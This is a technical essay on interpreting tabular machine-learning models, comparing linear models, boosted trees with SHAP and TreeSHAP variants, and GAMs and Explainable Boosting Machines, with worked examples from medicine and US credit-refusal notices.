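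In this experiment, a model is "interpretable" if it relies on the features that produced the outcome. The linear model is still the easier one to read, because its 79 coefficients describe exactly what it does. They are misleading only when read as a description of what causes death, but many people who fit linear models to medical data want that description.

Zachary Lipton had already attacked the assumption that linear models are always the interpretable choice. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he argued that the answer depends on which of three properties people have in mind:

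- Simulatability, or whether a person can work through the whole model. A linear model loses this when it has too many features.
- Decomposability, or whether each part has a meaning of its own. A linear model loses this when its inputs are heavily engineered.
- Algorithmic transparency, or whether we understand the procedure itself. Here Lipton agreed that linear models have the advantage.

Lipton was comparing linear models with deep networks, but the argument carries over to trees. It also affects the repair suggested above, since a reader has to combine two coefficients to see the effect of BMI once BMI squared is added. This makes the model a little harder to interpret when it is done for one feature, and harder still if the analyst adds dozens of terms. Lipton also observed that linear models seem to have a better track record in studying the natural world, although he knew of no theoretical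 reason why.

The usual argument for linear models is that they are decomposable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, still counts them as decomposable because the size and sign of each weight "directly indicate contribution". The weights do indicate each feature's contribution to the prediction, but the simulation shows that they can be wrong about its contribution to the outcome, and people easily confuse the two.

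The journal version cites a brain-imaging paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe and colleagues, 2014), for the problem of model mismatch. That paper supports the warning about linear weights but gives less support to the case for trees. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus interference, and a second records only the interference. The best estimate of the signal is the first reading minus the second, so the second sensor gets a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as the first sensor's, although it records none of the signal.

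The linear model in this example is exactly right, so there is no mismatch. Any accurate model has to use the second sensor, including boosted trees. A more flexible model can therefore remove the misplaced credit that comes from unmodelled curves, but not the credit a feature gets for cancelling noise. Reading a SHAP plot of a boosted model as a list of causes can lead to the same mistake as reading regression coefficients that way.

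### Testing the explanations themselves

Interpretability in Lundberg's sense is about explaining single predictions, which the simulation does not directly test. The evidence on such explanations comes from the benchmark of explanation methods and a small study of human intuition.

*Explainable AI for Trees* scored eight explanation methods on 21 metrics. Three cover running time, local accuracy and consistency. The other 18 combine six tests with three ways of hiding a feature. The journal version has only 15 metrics because it drops one of those ways, estimating hidden features from the visible ones.

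One of the six tests starts with every feature hidden and reveals them in order, beginning with the one that has the most positive credit. The better the explanation, the faster the model's output should rise. For Model B, the risk score based on cough and fever, and a patient with both symptoms, SHAP ranks Cough first, so the output goes from 25 to 50 to 90. The Saabas method ranks Fever first, so the output goes from 25 to 45 to 90. The SHAP order does slightly better. Other tests hide features instead of revealing them, or start with the most negative credit.

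To combine the metrics, the team rescaled each one so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 1, then sorted the methods by their average score. The ranking therefore hides the size of the differences, since the best method on a metric scores 1 whether it wins by a small or a large margin. The team also left out tests that retrain the model without a feature, arguing that these can mislead when columns are correlated because the retrained model can switch to a similar column. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain one fixed model, but it means that no metric measures whether the highly ranked features are needed for accurate predictions.

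These scores compare ways of explaining tree models, and none compares an explained tree model with a linear model. Even if TreeSHAP scored best on every metric, the scores would not support the claim that boosted trees are more interpretable than linear models.

In the study of human intuition, 33 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk divided the credit for a prediction among the features in 12 scenarios, based on four small models. The methods based on Shapley values matched the participants' consensus in all 12 scenarios, while the Saabas method differed from it in some. This test was broader than the earlier one, which used 34 people and a single tree, and it suggests that Shapley values divide credit in a way that people find natural.

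But people who find a division of credit natural in a model they can work out in their heads might still be confused by a model with 333 features. The participants also did not have to use the explanations for anything. A harder test would give one group the SHAP values for a real boosted model and another group the coefficients of a real linear one, then compare how well each group predicts its model's behaviour or spots the model's mistakes.

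## From 2019: the case for models that are readable by design

An analyst can train a model that needs no separate explanation, instead of explaining a boosted model with SHAP plots. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2019, a few months before the TreeSHAP paper. Rudin wrote about decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm.

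### Rudin's argument

Rudin describes an explanation as a second model that imitates a black box. The imitation cannot be perfect, because if it were, we could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and the people who rely on the explanation don't know which cases those are.

An explanation can also match the predictions while using the wrong features. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear model of COMPAS could put weight on race even if COMPAS ignores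 it. The linear model in Lundberg's simulation made the same kind of error when it gave weight to irrelevant columns to compensate for a curve it could not fit.

Complicated models also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half the forms contain an error. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. A judge can check three rules by hand and see that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

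Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. She writes that on structured data with meaningful columns, boosted trees and neural networks often do no better than much simpler models. Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. But this is one expert's experience, and a benchmark on many datasets would be better evidence.

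She proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### The case for explaining boosted trees anyway

TreeSHAP doesn't quite fit Rudin's description of an explanation. It doesn't train a second model, and its credits add up to the boosted model's prediction for every patient, so the 90% argument does not apply.

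Her complaint that explanations leave out too much does apply. Model B, the risk score with an average of 25, predicts 90 for the patient with a cough and a fever, and the SHAP values are 35 for Cough and 30 for Fever. A different model could start at 25, add 35 for a cough or subtract 35 for no cough, and add or subtract 30 for fever in the same way. It would give this patient the same prediction and SHAP values. But if the cough cleared up, Model B's prediction would fall to 0 and the other model's to 20. A doctor who sees only the SHAP values cannot tell which will happen.

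For some purposes a list of feature credits is enough. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023), by researchers at the US lender Discover Financial Services, points out that feature credits for individual predictions can identify these factors. A lender can keep the tree model that predicts best and still tell each applicant what counted most.

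Readable models can also take more work to build. Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts who know how to make them, and that finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem. She argues that in high-stakes decisions, avoiding a flawed model is worth the extra work.

A rejected applicant may also want to know the fewest things they could change to get the loan. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved that this is easy to find for a single decision tree or a linear model but NP-complete for an ensemble of trees. They also proved that computing Shapley values for an ensemble's yes-or-no decision is #P-hard. TreeSHAP avoids this difficulty because it explains the sum of the trees' outputs before the model turns it into a decision. Both problems become tractable for ensembles of only a few trees, but boosted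 models usually have hundreds.

### Boosting one feature at a time

Generalized additive models (GAMs) are the readable models closest to boosted trees. A GAM adds up one function per feature:

$$g\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\bigr) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $g$ leaves the predicted value unchanged if the outcome is a number and converts probabilities to log-odds if the outcome is yes or no. Each $f_j$ can have any shape but depends on only one feature, so a reader can plot it as a curve, and the curves together are the whole model. The boosted model for the four hospital patients is already a GAM, because one of its trees uses only age and the other uses only blood pressure. A GAM also makes the applicant's question easy to answer, because the possible gain from changing one feature doesn't depend on the others. The applicant should start with the feature that offers the largest gain.

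Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) are GAMs made of boosted trees. Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues published the main algorithm in 2013, and Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft released the EBM as part of their InterpretML package in 2019. Training starts like ordinary boosting, except that each tree may use only one feature. The algorithm fits a small tree to the current errors using the first feature, shrinks it heavily and adds it to the model. It repeats this for each feature in turn, cycling through all of them thousands of times. Because each step is tiny, the order of the features hardly matters.

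At the end, the algorithm adds up all the trees that use age, which gives a step-shaped curve for age. Doing the same for every feature reduces thousands of trees to one curve per feature, which the algorithm stores as a table. It also repeats the training on different samples of the rows and averages the curves to make them less jagged.

A GAM of this kind cannot represent interactions. For Model B, the best it can do is the linear equation that predicts 70 instead of 90 for a patient with both symptoms. EBMs fix this with pairwise terms:

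$$g\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\bigr) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The algorithm keeps the finished curves fixed and estimates how much of the remaining error each pair of features could remove. It then boosts again on the best pairs, with each tree using only the two features in one pair. In Model B, the pairwise term adds 20 for patients with both symptoms or neither and subtracts 20 for patients with exactly one, which makes the model exact. Each pairwise term can still be plotted, as a heatmap. An EBM has no terms for three or more features.

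### Asthma and pneumonia

The standard example in favour of readable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network had an 86% chance of giving a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But a model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

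The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission would have sent home the people who most needed treatment. The team chose logistic regression over the neural network because nobody could check what else the network had learned.

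In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem using a GAM with pairwise terms. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of heart disease. Doctors could delete or redraw such a term without changing the rest of the model. The model was slightly more accurate than a random forest and boosted trees on the same patients.

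SHAP plots would probably have exposed the asthma problem too, since patients with asthma would have had negative values. Either way, someone has to look at the plot and know that asthma is dangerous. Ordinary boosted trees are harder to repair, because hundreds of trees may use asthma in combination with other features, so an analyst can't simply delete its effect. If the analyst drops the asthma column and retrains, the model may learn the same pattern from related columns.

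Editing a curve avoids this, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits. The team tested it with seven data scientists who already built GAMs at work, so the test is little evidence of how well doctors could use it.

### When SHAP values are the model

For a GAM without pairwise terms, the SHAP values and the curves turn out to be the same thing. The derivation for linear models carries over, with a curve $f_j(x_j)$ in place of each $\beta_j x_j$. Under interventional SHAP, learning feature $i$ changes the average output by the same amount whichever features are already known, and that amount is its SHAP value:

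$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$$

In a GAM, a feature's SHAP value is its curve $f_i$ minus the curve's average. A dependence plot therefore has no vertical spread at any feature value, and its dots trace out $f_i$, shifted up or down by a constant. From the plots for every feature and the average output, a reader can reconstruct the whole model. So for a GAM, Lundberg's idea of building a global picture from local explanations works perfectly.

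Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved a more general form of this result. It holds even if the features are strongly correlated, because interventional SHAP ignores the known features when it fills in the unknown ones. If the value function accounts for correlations, the result requires independent features. They also tested this on a GAM trained on US census data, using the ordinary Kernel SHAP software, and the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

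Their paper also describes what happens when features interact. Any model can be written as a constant, plus a function for each feature, plus a function for each pair, and so on up to a function of all the features at once. Interventional SHAP corresponds to one particular way of writing the model like this, and the SHAP value splits each function equally among the features in it:

$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac12 \sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac13 \sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \cdots$$

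For the patient with both symptoms in Model B, this gives the same split as the SHAP interaction values. Cough's value of 35 is its own effect of 25 plus half of the pairwise effect of 20.

A feature's interactions can also cancel out. If a feature adds 10 to a prediction through one interaction and subtracts 10 through another, its SHAP value can be zero. Boosted trees six questions deep can contain interactions among up to six features, and SHAP values compress all of them into one number per feature.

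*InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests training a GAM on the same data to check whether SHAP explains the model adequately. If the GAM predicts much worse than the boosted trees, interactions matter and the SHAP plots leave out a lot. If it predicts about as well, the plots are probably adequate, but the analyst then has little reason to keep the boosted trees.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

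*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard for models of tabular data, compared EBMs with ordinary boosted trees on 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so a model with a 400-point lead over another should win on about 10 datasets for every one it loses. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points.

| Model | Default settings | Tuned, with several versions combined |
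|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1,206 | 1,532 |
| CatBoost | 1,432 | 1,489 |
| XGBoost | 1,229 | 1,446 |
| EBM | 1,202 | 1,292 |

With default settings, the EBM performs about as well as XGBoost and LightGBM. After tuning, it trails LightGBM by 240 points, so LightGBM should beat it on about four out of five datasets. Tuning helps the EBM much less, perhaps because it can only learn interactions between pairs of features, while ordinary boosted trees can learn more complicated ones.

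Elo ratings count wins and ignore their size. Erickson and colleagues also compared each model's error with that of the best model on each dataset. On average, the best model's error was 14.4% lower than the tuned EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. This suggests the EBM's error was roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's. EBMs predicted faster, though, because they only look up values in tables. The tuned EBM took 0.02 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, while the three boosted-tree libraries took 0.08 to 0.33 seconds.

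The gap seems to depend on the type of task. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), XGBoost beat a GAM without pairwise terms on 12 of 14 datasets with numerical outcomes, but on only 5 of 10 with categorical outcomes. The models were not tuned for each dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found a similar split. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, led on numerical outcomes, but no method was reliably best on categorical ones. That benchmark left out ordinary boosted trees, so it cannot measure the gap directly.

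These results partly support Rudin. Most of her examples, such as predicting arrest or illness, have yes-or-no outcomes, and the choice of model seems to matter least for those tasks.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, supported her view more firmly. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. The word "strict" matters because a readable model can match a black box on many datasets and still be less accurate on average, as the EBM is on TabArena.

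Whether a 7% higher error is acceptable depends on the use. A lender with millions of customers might lose a lot of money from it. A hospital might accept it for a model whose mistakes doctors can find and correct, especially if the difference is smaller than the errors in the hospital's own records.

### What people make of the plots

All of this assumes that people can read the plots. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They watched 11 data scientists use SHAP plots and InterpretML's GAM plots to look for common problems in a model and its data, then surveyed 197 more. Participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. This happened with both tools, so a readable model alone does not solve the problem. Doctors or judges would probably find the plots at least as hard to read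 as these data scientists did.

GAMs with similar accuracy on the same data can have quite different curves, according to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), which gives the example of models that predict demand for shared bikes. Even an analyst who reads the plots correctly could easily mistake an accident of training for a real pattern in demand if they see only one of these models.

Pairwise terms make a GAM harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* describes one for hourly bike rentals in which the effect of the hour is spread across one curve and seven heatmaps. To find out how much the hour contributed to one prediction, a reader has to divide the value in each heatmap between two features. This requires an explanation method such as SHAP, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

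The paper proposes replacing the heatmaps with several curves per feature, each with a simple condition. For example, 8 am adds 246 rentals to the prediction on working days and subtracts 122 on days off. To test the idea, the team asked 25 people, 13 of whom described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, how the prediction would change if the hour changed. Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with the conditional curves and 34% with the usual curve and heatmaps. Those 13 scored 65% and 31%.

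The team was testing its own method. It also did not vary the order in which people saw the two kinds of plot, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference. But the low score for heatmaps is hard to dismiss, because even the experts got more than two thirds of those questions wrong.

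## From 2020: which question TreeSHAP values answer

The uniqueness theorem does not determine the value function, which is the rule for handling unknown features, so the analyst must choose one. In 2020 researchers disagreed about which to choose, and they showed that the original, path-dependent TreeSHAP follows neither of the two main candidates.

### Two ways to fill in the unknown

Suppose a model gives a risk score of 100 to patients with a fever and 0 to everyone else. The table also has a column for chills, which the model ignores. Half the patients have a fever. Chills occur in 80% of patients with a fever and 20% of those without.

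What does the model output for a patient if we know only that they have chills? The conditional expectation averages the model's output over patients who share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the patient's values of the known features $S$. Of the patients with chills, 80% have a fever, so the answer is 80. The marginal expectation keeps the patient's known values and fills in the rest from all patients, whether or not they resemble this one:

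$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The symbol $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the unknown features. Half of all patients have a fever, so the answer is now 50. Many papers call this version interventional, and interventional TreeSHAP estimates it from a background dataset.

For a patient with both a fever and chills, the two rules give:

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
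| Output, nothing known | 50 | 50 |
| Output, fever known | 100 | 100 |
| Output, chills known | 80 | 50 |
| Output, both known | 100 | 100 |
| SHAP value for fever | 35 | 50 |
| SHAP value for chills | 15 | 0 |

The conditional version gives chills 15 points, even though the model never uses that column, because chills are evidence of a fever. The marginal version gives chills zero points. The two versions would agree if chills and fever were independent.

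### The case for each

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum made a causal argument for the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). A model's inputs cause its output, so to find out what one input does, we should change it and leave the others alone, as in an experiment. Chills and fever go together in patients, but that correlation is not part of the model's calculation.

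Conditional SHAP values are useful for finding proxies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, which in effect meant by race. Suppose a lending model uses the neighbourhood and ignores a column for race. Marginal SHAP values for race are zero, so an auditor who relied on them might clear the model. Conditional values credit race to the extent that it predicts the neighbourhood.

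Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) concluded in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is best in general. They described marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data, and compared the two in credit risk and biological research. Someone who wants to know what a particular lending model did with an application needs the marginal version. A biologist who uses a model to look for genes linked to a disease cares about the data, and may not want a gene to get zero only because the model used a closely correlated one instead.

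That division of labour seems right to me, but the conditional version is hard to compute. With $M$ features, it needs the distribution of the unknown features for each of up to $2^M$ sets of known ones, and the model contains little of this information. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that the exact calculation is #P-hard when the distribution is the rows of the dataset. With some simple kinds of dependence between features, it is intractable even for a model that outputs one of its inputs.

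Conditional values also depend on which columns the analyst includes. In Model B, the risk score, a patient with a cough and a fever gets 35 for Cough and 30 for Fever. Suppose the hospital records coughs in two identical columns, and the model's predictions stay the same. The conditional version averages over every order in which the three columns can be added, and whichever cough column is added second contributes nothing. Kumar and colleagues' formulas then give each cough column 15.8 and Fever 33.3, so the two cough columns together now get less than Fever, whereas Cough got more than Fever before.

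Categorical features cause a similar problem. Software often splits a column such as blood group into several yes-or-no columns, and analysts then add up their SHAP values. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022) showed in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that this sum generally differs from the SHAP value of the original column, and that the encoding can change the other features' values too. They recommend treating the yes-or-no columns as one player in the Shapley game.

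### Inputs that no patient has

The marginal version avoids the duplicate problem when the model ignores the second column, but it fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, which creates rows that could not exist. If a table has columns for height, weight and BMI, the method will combine one patient's height and weight with another patient's BMI. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a column that is the product of two others.

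The training data contained no such rows, so the model's output for them is close to arbitrary. Marginal SHAP gives these outputs the same weight as any others. Two models that make the same prediction for every real patient can therefore have different marginal SHAP values.

A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on realistic rows but not on the artificial rows that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair. The attack would be harder with an ordinary boosted tree library, which gives the developer less direct control over the model's predictions away from the data.

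### What path-dependent TreeSHAP computes

Lundberg and colleagues presented the 2018 algorithm as a way to compute conditional expectations. Users objected in online discussions that it does not, and Van den Broeck and colleagues published a small counterexample. Six patients have two yes-or-no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
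| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 |

A tree splits on the first feature and then on the second. Suppose we know only that the second feature is no. Three patients match, and two of them also have a no for the first feature. The conditional expectation therefore gives a weight of ⅔ to the leaf where both features are no and ⅓ to the leaf where only the second is no.

TreeSHAP starts at the root, which splits on the unknown feature, so it follows both branches. Each branch received three training rows and gets a weight of ½. The algorithm reaches the splits on the second feature only after setting these weights, when it can no longer use that feature's value to adjust them. The two leaves get ½ each, which is the marginal answer.

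If we know the first feature instead, TreeSHAP takes one branch at the root and weights the two leaves below it by ⅔ and ⅓, which gives the conditional answer. So in a tree like this one, the algorithm uses the conditional value function when the known feature is at the root and the marginal one when it is below, and the result depends on which feature the tree splits on first.

### Two identical trees with opposite explanations

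Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, worked out how bad this can get. Their example has 2,500 rows and two features, each of which is either low or high:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Rows | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 500 | 10 |
| Low | High | 250 | −5 |
| High | Low | 250 | −5 |
| High | High | 1,500 | 10 |

Tree A splits on feature 1 and then on feature 2. Tree B splits on them in the opposite order. Both trees have the same four leaves and make the same prediction for every possible row.

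Take a row where both features are low. The prediction is 10 and the average is 7, so there are 3 points to divide. In Tree A, if only feature 1 is known, the algorithm goes to the low branch, which has 500 rows with an output of 10 and 250 with −5. The average is 5. If only feature 2 is known, the algorithm averages over the root, with a weight of 750/2,500 for the leaf worth 10 and 1,750/2,500 for the leaf worth −5. The result is −0.5. The SHAP value of feature 1 is then

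$$\tfrac12\bigl[(5 - 7) + (10 - (-0.5))\bigr] = 4.25$$

and feature 2 gets the remaining −1.25. In Tree B the numbers swap:

| | Tree A | Tree B | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, feature 1 known | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Output, feature 2 known | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| SHAP value, feature 1 | 4.25 | −1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SHAP value, feature 2 | −1.25 | 4.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

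The two features play identical roles in the model and in the data, so any sensible rule should give them 1.5 each, as the marginal and conditional versions do. Path-dependent TreeSHAP assigns feature 1 a positive value in one tree and a negative value in the other. More data does not help, because the algorithm gives 4.25 however many rows it has.

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* gives another pair of trees that compute the same function. Their first splits reduce the error by almost exactly the same amount, so even though the training algorithm chooses the better split, a slightly different sample could lead to either tree. For 27% of the data, the prediction is about 0.74 below average. Path-dependent TreeSHAP divides this into −0.49 for the first feature and −0.25 for the second in one tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 in the other, so which feature is more important depends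 on the tree.

Some of the errors should cancel across the many trees of a boosted model. If half the trees in the two-feature example were like Tree A and half like Tree B, the average would be 1.5 for each feature. But boosting algorithms do not choose the order of splits at random, so there is no reason to expect an even mix.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the problem in real data, using XGBoost models for 96 datasets. They compared path-dependent estimates of the importance of single features and interactions with marginal estimates based on all the available rows. In 33 datasets, the two estimates differed by more than 30% for leading features or interactions. In a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, the marginal estimates showed that being a husband slightly raised the prediction at prime working age, while being a wife had an effect near zero or slightly negative.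 The path-dependent estimates showed no effect for either.

These experiments measure how far the path-dependent method is from the marginal version, which is assumed to be correct. An analyst who wants conditional values would need a different test. Still, a 30% discrepancy in a third of the datasets is too common to ignore.

### Why the uniqueness theorem does not rule this out

Trees A and B compute the same function but get different SHAP values because they define different value functions. Lundberg and Lee's theorem shows that SHAP values are the only fair division of the credit for a given value function. Tree A's value function has outputs of 7, 5, −0.5 and 10 for the four sets of known features, which give unique Shapley values of 4.25 and −1.25. Tree B's value function has its own unique Shapley values.

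The consistency property holds in the same narrow sense, because it applies to contributions as the value function defines them. Feature 1's contributions differ between Tree A and Tree B, even though the two trees make the same predictions.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP lacks implementation invariance, which requires that two models with the same outputs get the same explanations. The marginal and conditional versions both have it, since they depend only on the model's function and the data. The gap is awkward because Lundberg and colleagues had criticised the Saabas method for crediting features according to their place in the tree. Path-dependent TreeSHAP fixes that problem when features are independent, as in the Cough and Fever example, but when they are correlated, its values again depend on the order of the splits.

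### Background data and other repairs

Interventional TreeSHAP gives the same answer for Tree A and Tree B, because it only uses the outputs of the leaves that real and hybrid rows reach. But the analyst has to choose a background dataset. A small one makes the estimates noisy, because the expected squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of background rows. Liu and colleagues tested this on 96 datasets. In 18 of them, estimates from 50 background rows differed by more than 30% from estimates based on all rows. With 100 background rows, the difference was that large in 9 datasets. They suggest computing the explanations with 100 rows and again with 200 to see whether they agree.

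The choice of rows matters as well as their number, because the background determines what the prediction is compared with. In Model B, for a patient with both symptoms, Fever gets all the credit if the background patients have only a cough, but less credit than Cough if they have neither symptom. A larger sample does not settle which comparison the analyst should make.

CatBoost models offer a way to avoid the separate background dataset. CatBoost grows symmetric trees, where every split at the same depth asks the same question. Their leaves form a complete grid, so the number of training rows in each leaf is enough to work out the marginal expectation. Tree A is symmetric. Its leaf counts show that 750 of the 2,500 rows have a low value for feature 2, and the marginal values follow from such totals. (Path-dependent TreeSHAP has the same counts but combines them differently.)

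*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* turns this into an exact formula. The program computes the SHAP values for every leaf of every tree once, stores them in a table and looks them up for each new row. The result reflects the whole training set rather than a sample of a few hundred rows. XGBoost and LightGBM still need background data because their trees are usually not symmetric and their leaf counts don't contain all the totals the formula needs. Woodelf and other recent algorithms make it practical to use a large background dataset.

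Amoukou and colleagues tried to fix the conditional version instead. For each leaf compatible with the known features, their Leaf estimator takes the training rows that meet the leaf's conditions on those features and computes the share that also meet its other conditions. It then rescales the shares to sum to 1. In the example with six patients, this gives the correct weights of ⅔ and ⅓. For continuous features it is still an approximation, because it groups all patients on the same side of a cut point.

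One test compared TreeSHAP with the Leaf estimator on a random forest trained on 10,000 simulated rows with five features, all correlated at 0.7. Because the data were simulated, the true conditional values could be calculated. The relative errors, added up over the five features, averaged 3.31 for TreeSHAP and 0.90 for the Leaf estimator, or about 66% and 18% per feature. The two methods performed about equally well when the features were independent. However, the Leaf estimator took 64 seconds to explain 1,000 predictions on a census dataset, compared with 3.3 seconds for TreeSHAP, and its running time can grow exponentially with tree depth.

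### Credit for a branch the model did not take

Even an exact calculation with independent features can give surprising results. Amoukou and colleagues describe a model that uses one pair of features in some cases and another pair in others. For example, a score might equal the blood test result for inpatients and the urine test result for outpatients, where half the patients are inpatients, both results average zero, and all the columns are independent.

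An inpatient has a blood result of 0 and a urine result of 10, so the score is 0. The model did not use the urine result for this patient, but the urine result's SHAP value is +2.5, and the value for being an inpatient is −2.5. When the urine result is added before the ward is known, the patient could still be an outpatient, so the expected score rises to 5. Adding the ward then lowers it by 5.

This makes sense as an answer to how each piece of information moves the expected score away from the average, but it is the wrong answer for a doctor who wants to know which test the score was based on. Switching between the marginal and conditional versions does not help because they agree here.

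### Which variant the software uses

The built-in explanations in XGBoost and LightGBM are path-dependent. XGBoost's newer Quadrature-TreeSHAP code does not change which question they answer.

The SHAP package offers both variants. Interventional is the documented default, according to *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, but it needs background data. Without any, the package falls back to the path-dependent variant. Two analysts can therefore get different values for the same XGBoost model because only one of them passed in a dataset. Anyone reporting SHAP values from a tree model should state which variant they used and, if it was interventional, which background rows.

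### Reasons for refusing credit

The choice has legal consequences in US lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation, these must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the requirement remains in force.

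The wording seems to exclude conditional values, since they can credit a feature that the model never used. Path-dependent values are also hard to defend. Suppose Tree A and Tree B output a risk score and the lender refuses applicants who score 10. With path-dependent values, the notice for Tree A would give feature 1 as the reason and count feature 2 in the applicant's favour. The notice for Tree B would swap the two features, although both models treat every applicant the same way.

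The lender still has choices to make with the marginal version. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure for writing these notices that Wells Fargo researchers proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related columns into factors such as credit history, then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of one approved reference profile among those factors. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons. This amounts to interventional SHAP with a single background row.

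The choice of reference profile can change which reason ranks first. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to an applicant's log-odds of default for each percentage point of available credit they use, and 0.5 for each late payment. An applicant uses 90% of their credit and has four late payments.

| Reference profile | Share for credit use | Share for late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: 10% in use, no late payments | 4 | 2 |
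| Barely approved: 70% in use, no late payments | 1 | 2 |

The main reason is credit use when the applicant is compared with the strong profile, and late payments when compared with the barely approved one. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each column, and also discussed using the nearest point at which the applicant would be approved.

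Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The lender's notice has to give the reasons for refusing the application rather than approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those who scored at or just above the passing mark. The argument is good, but the interpretation's other example uses the average of all applicants, and the rules do not require a particular method.

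Interactions are harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the stated reasons. If the credit use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

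Ranking factors by how much the score would improve if the applicant fixed each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. A penalty might apply when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, fixing only one would not improve the score, so the notice would name neither factor, although together they could be the whole reason for the refusal.

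## 2021 to 2024: boosted trees against neural networks trained on each table

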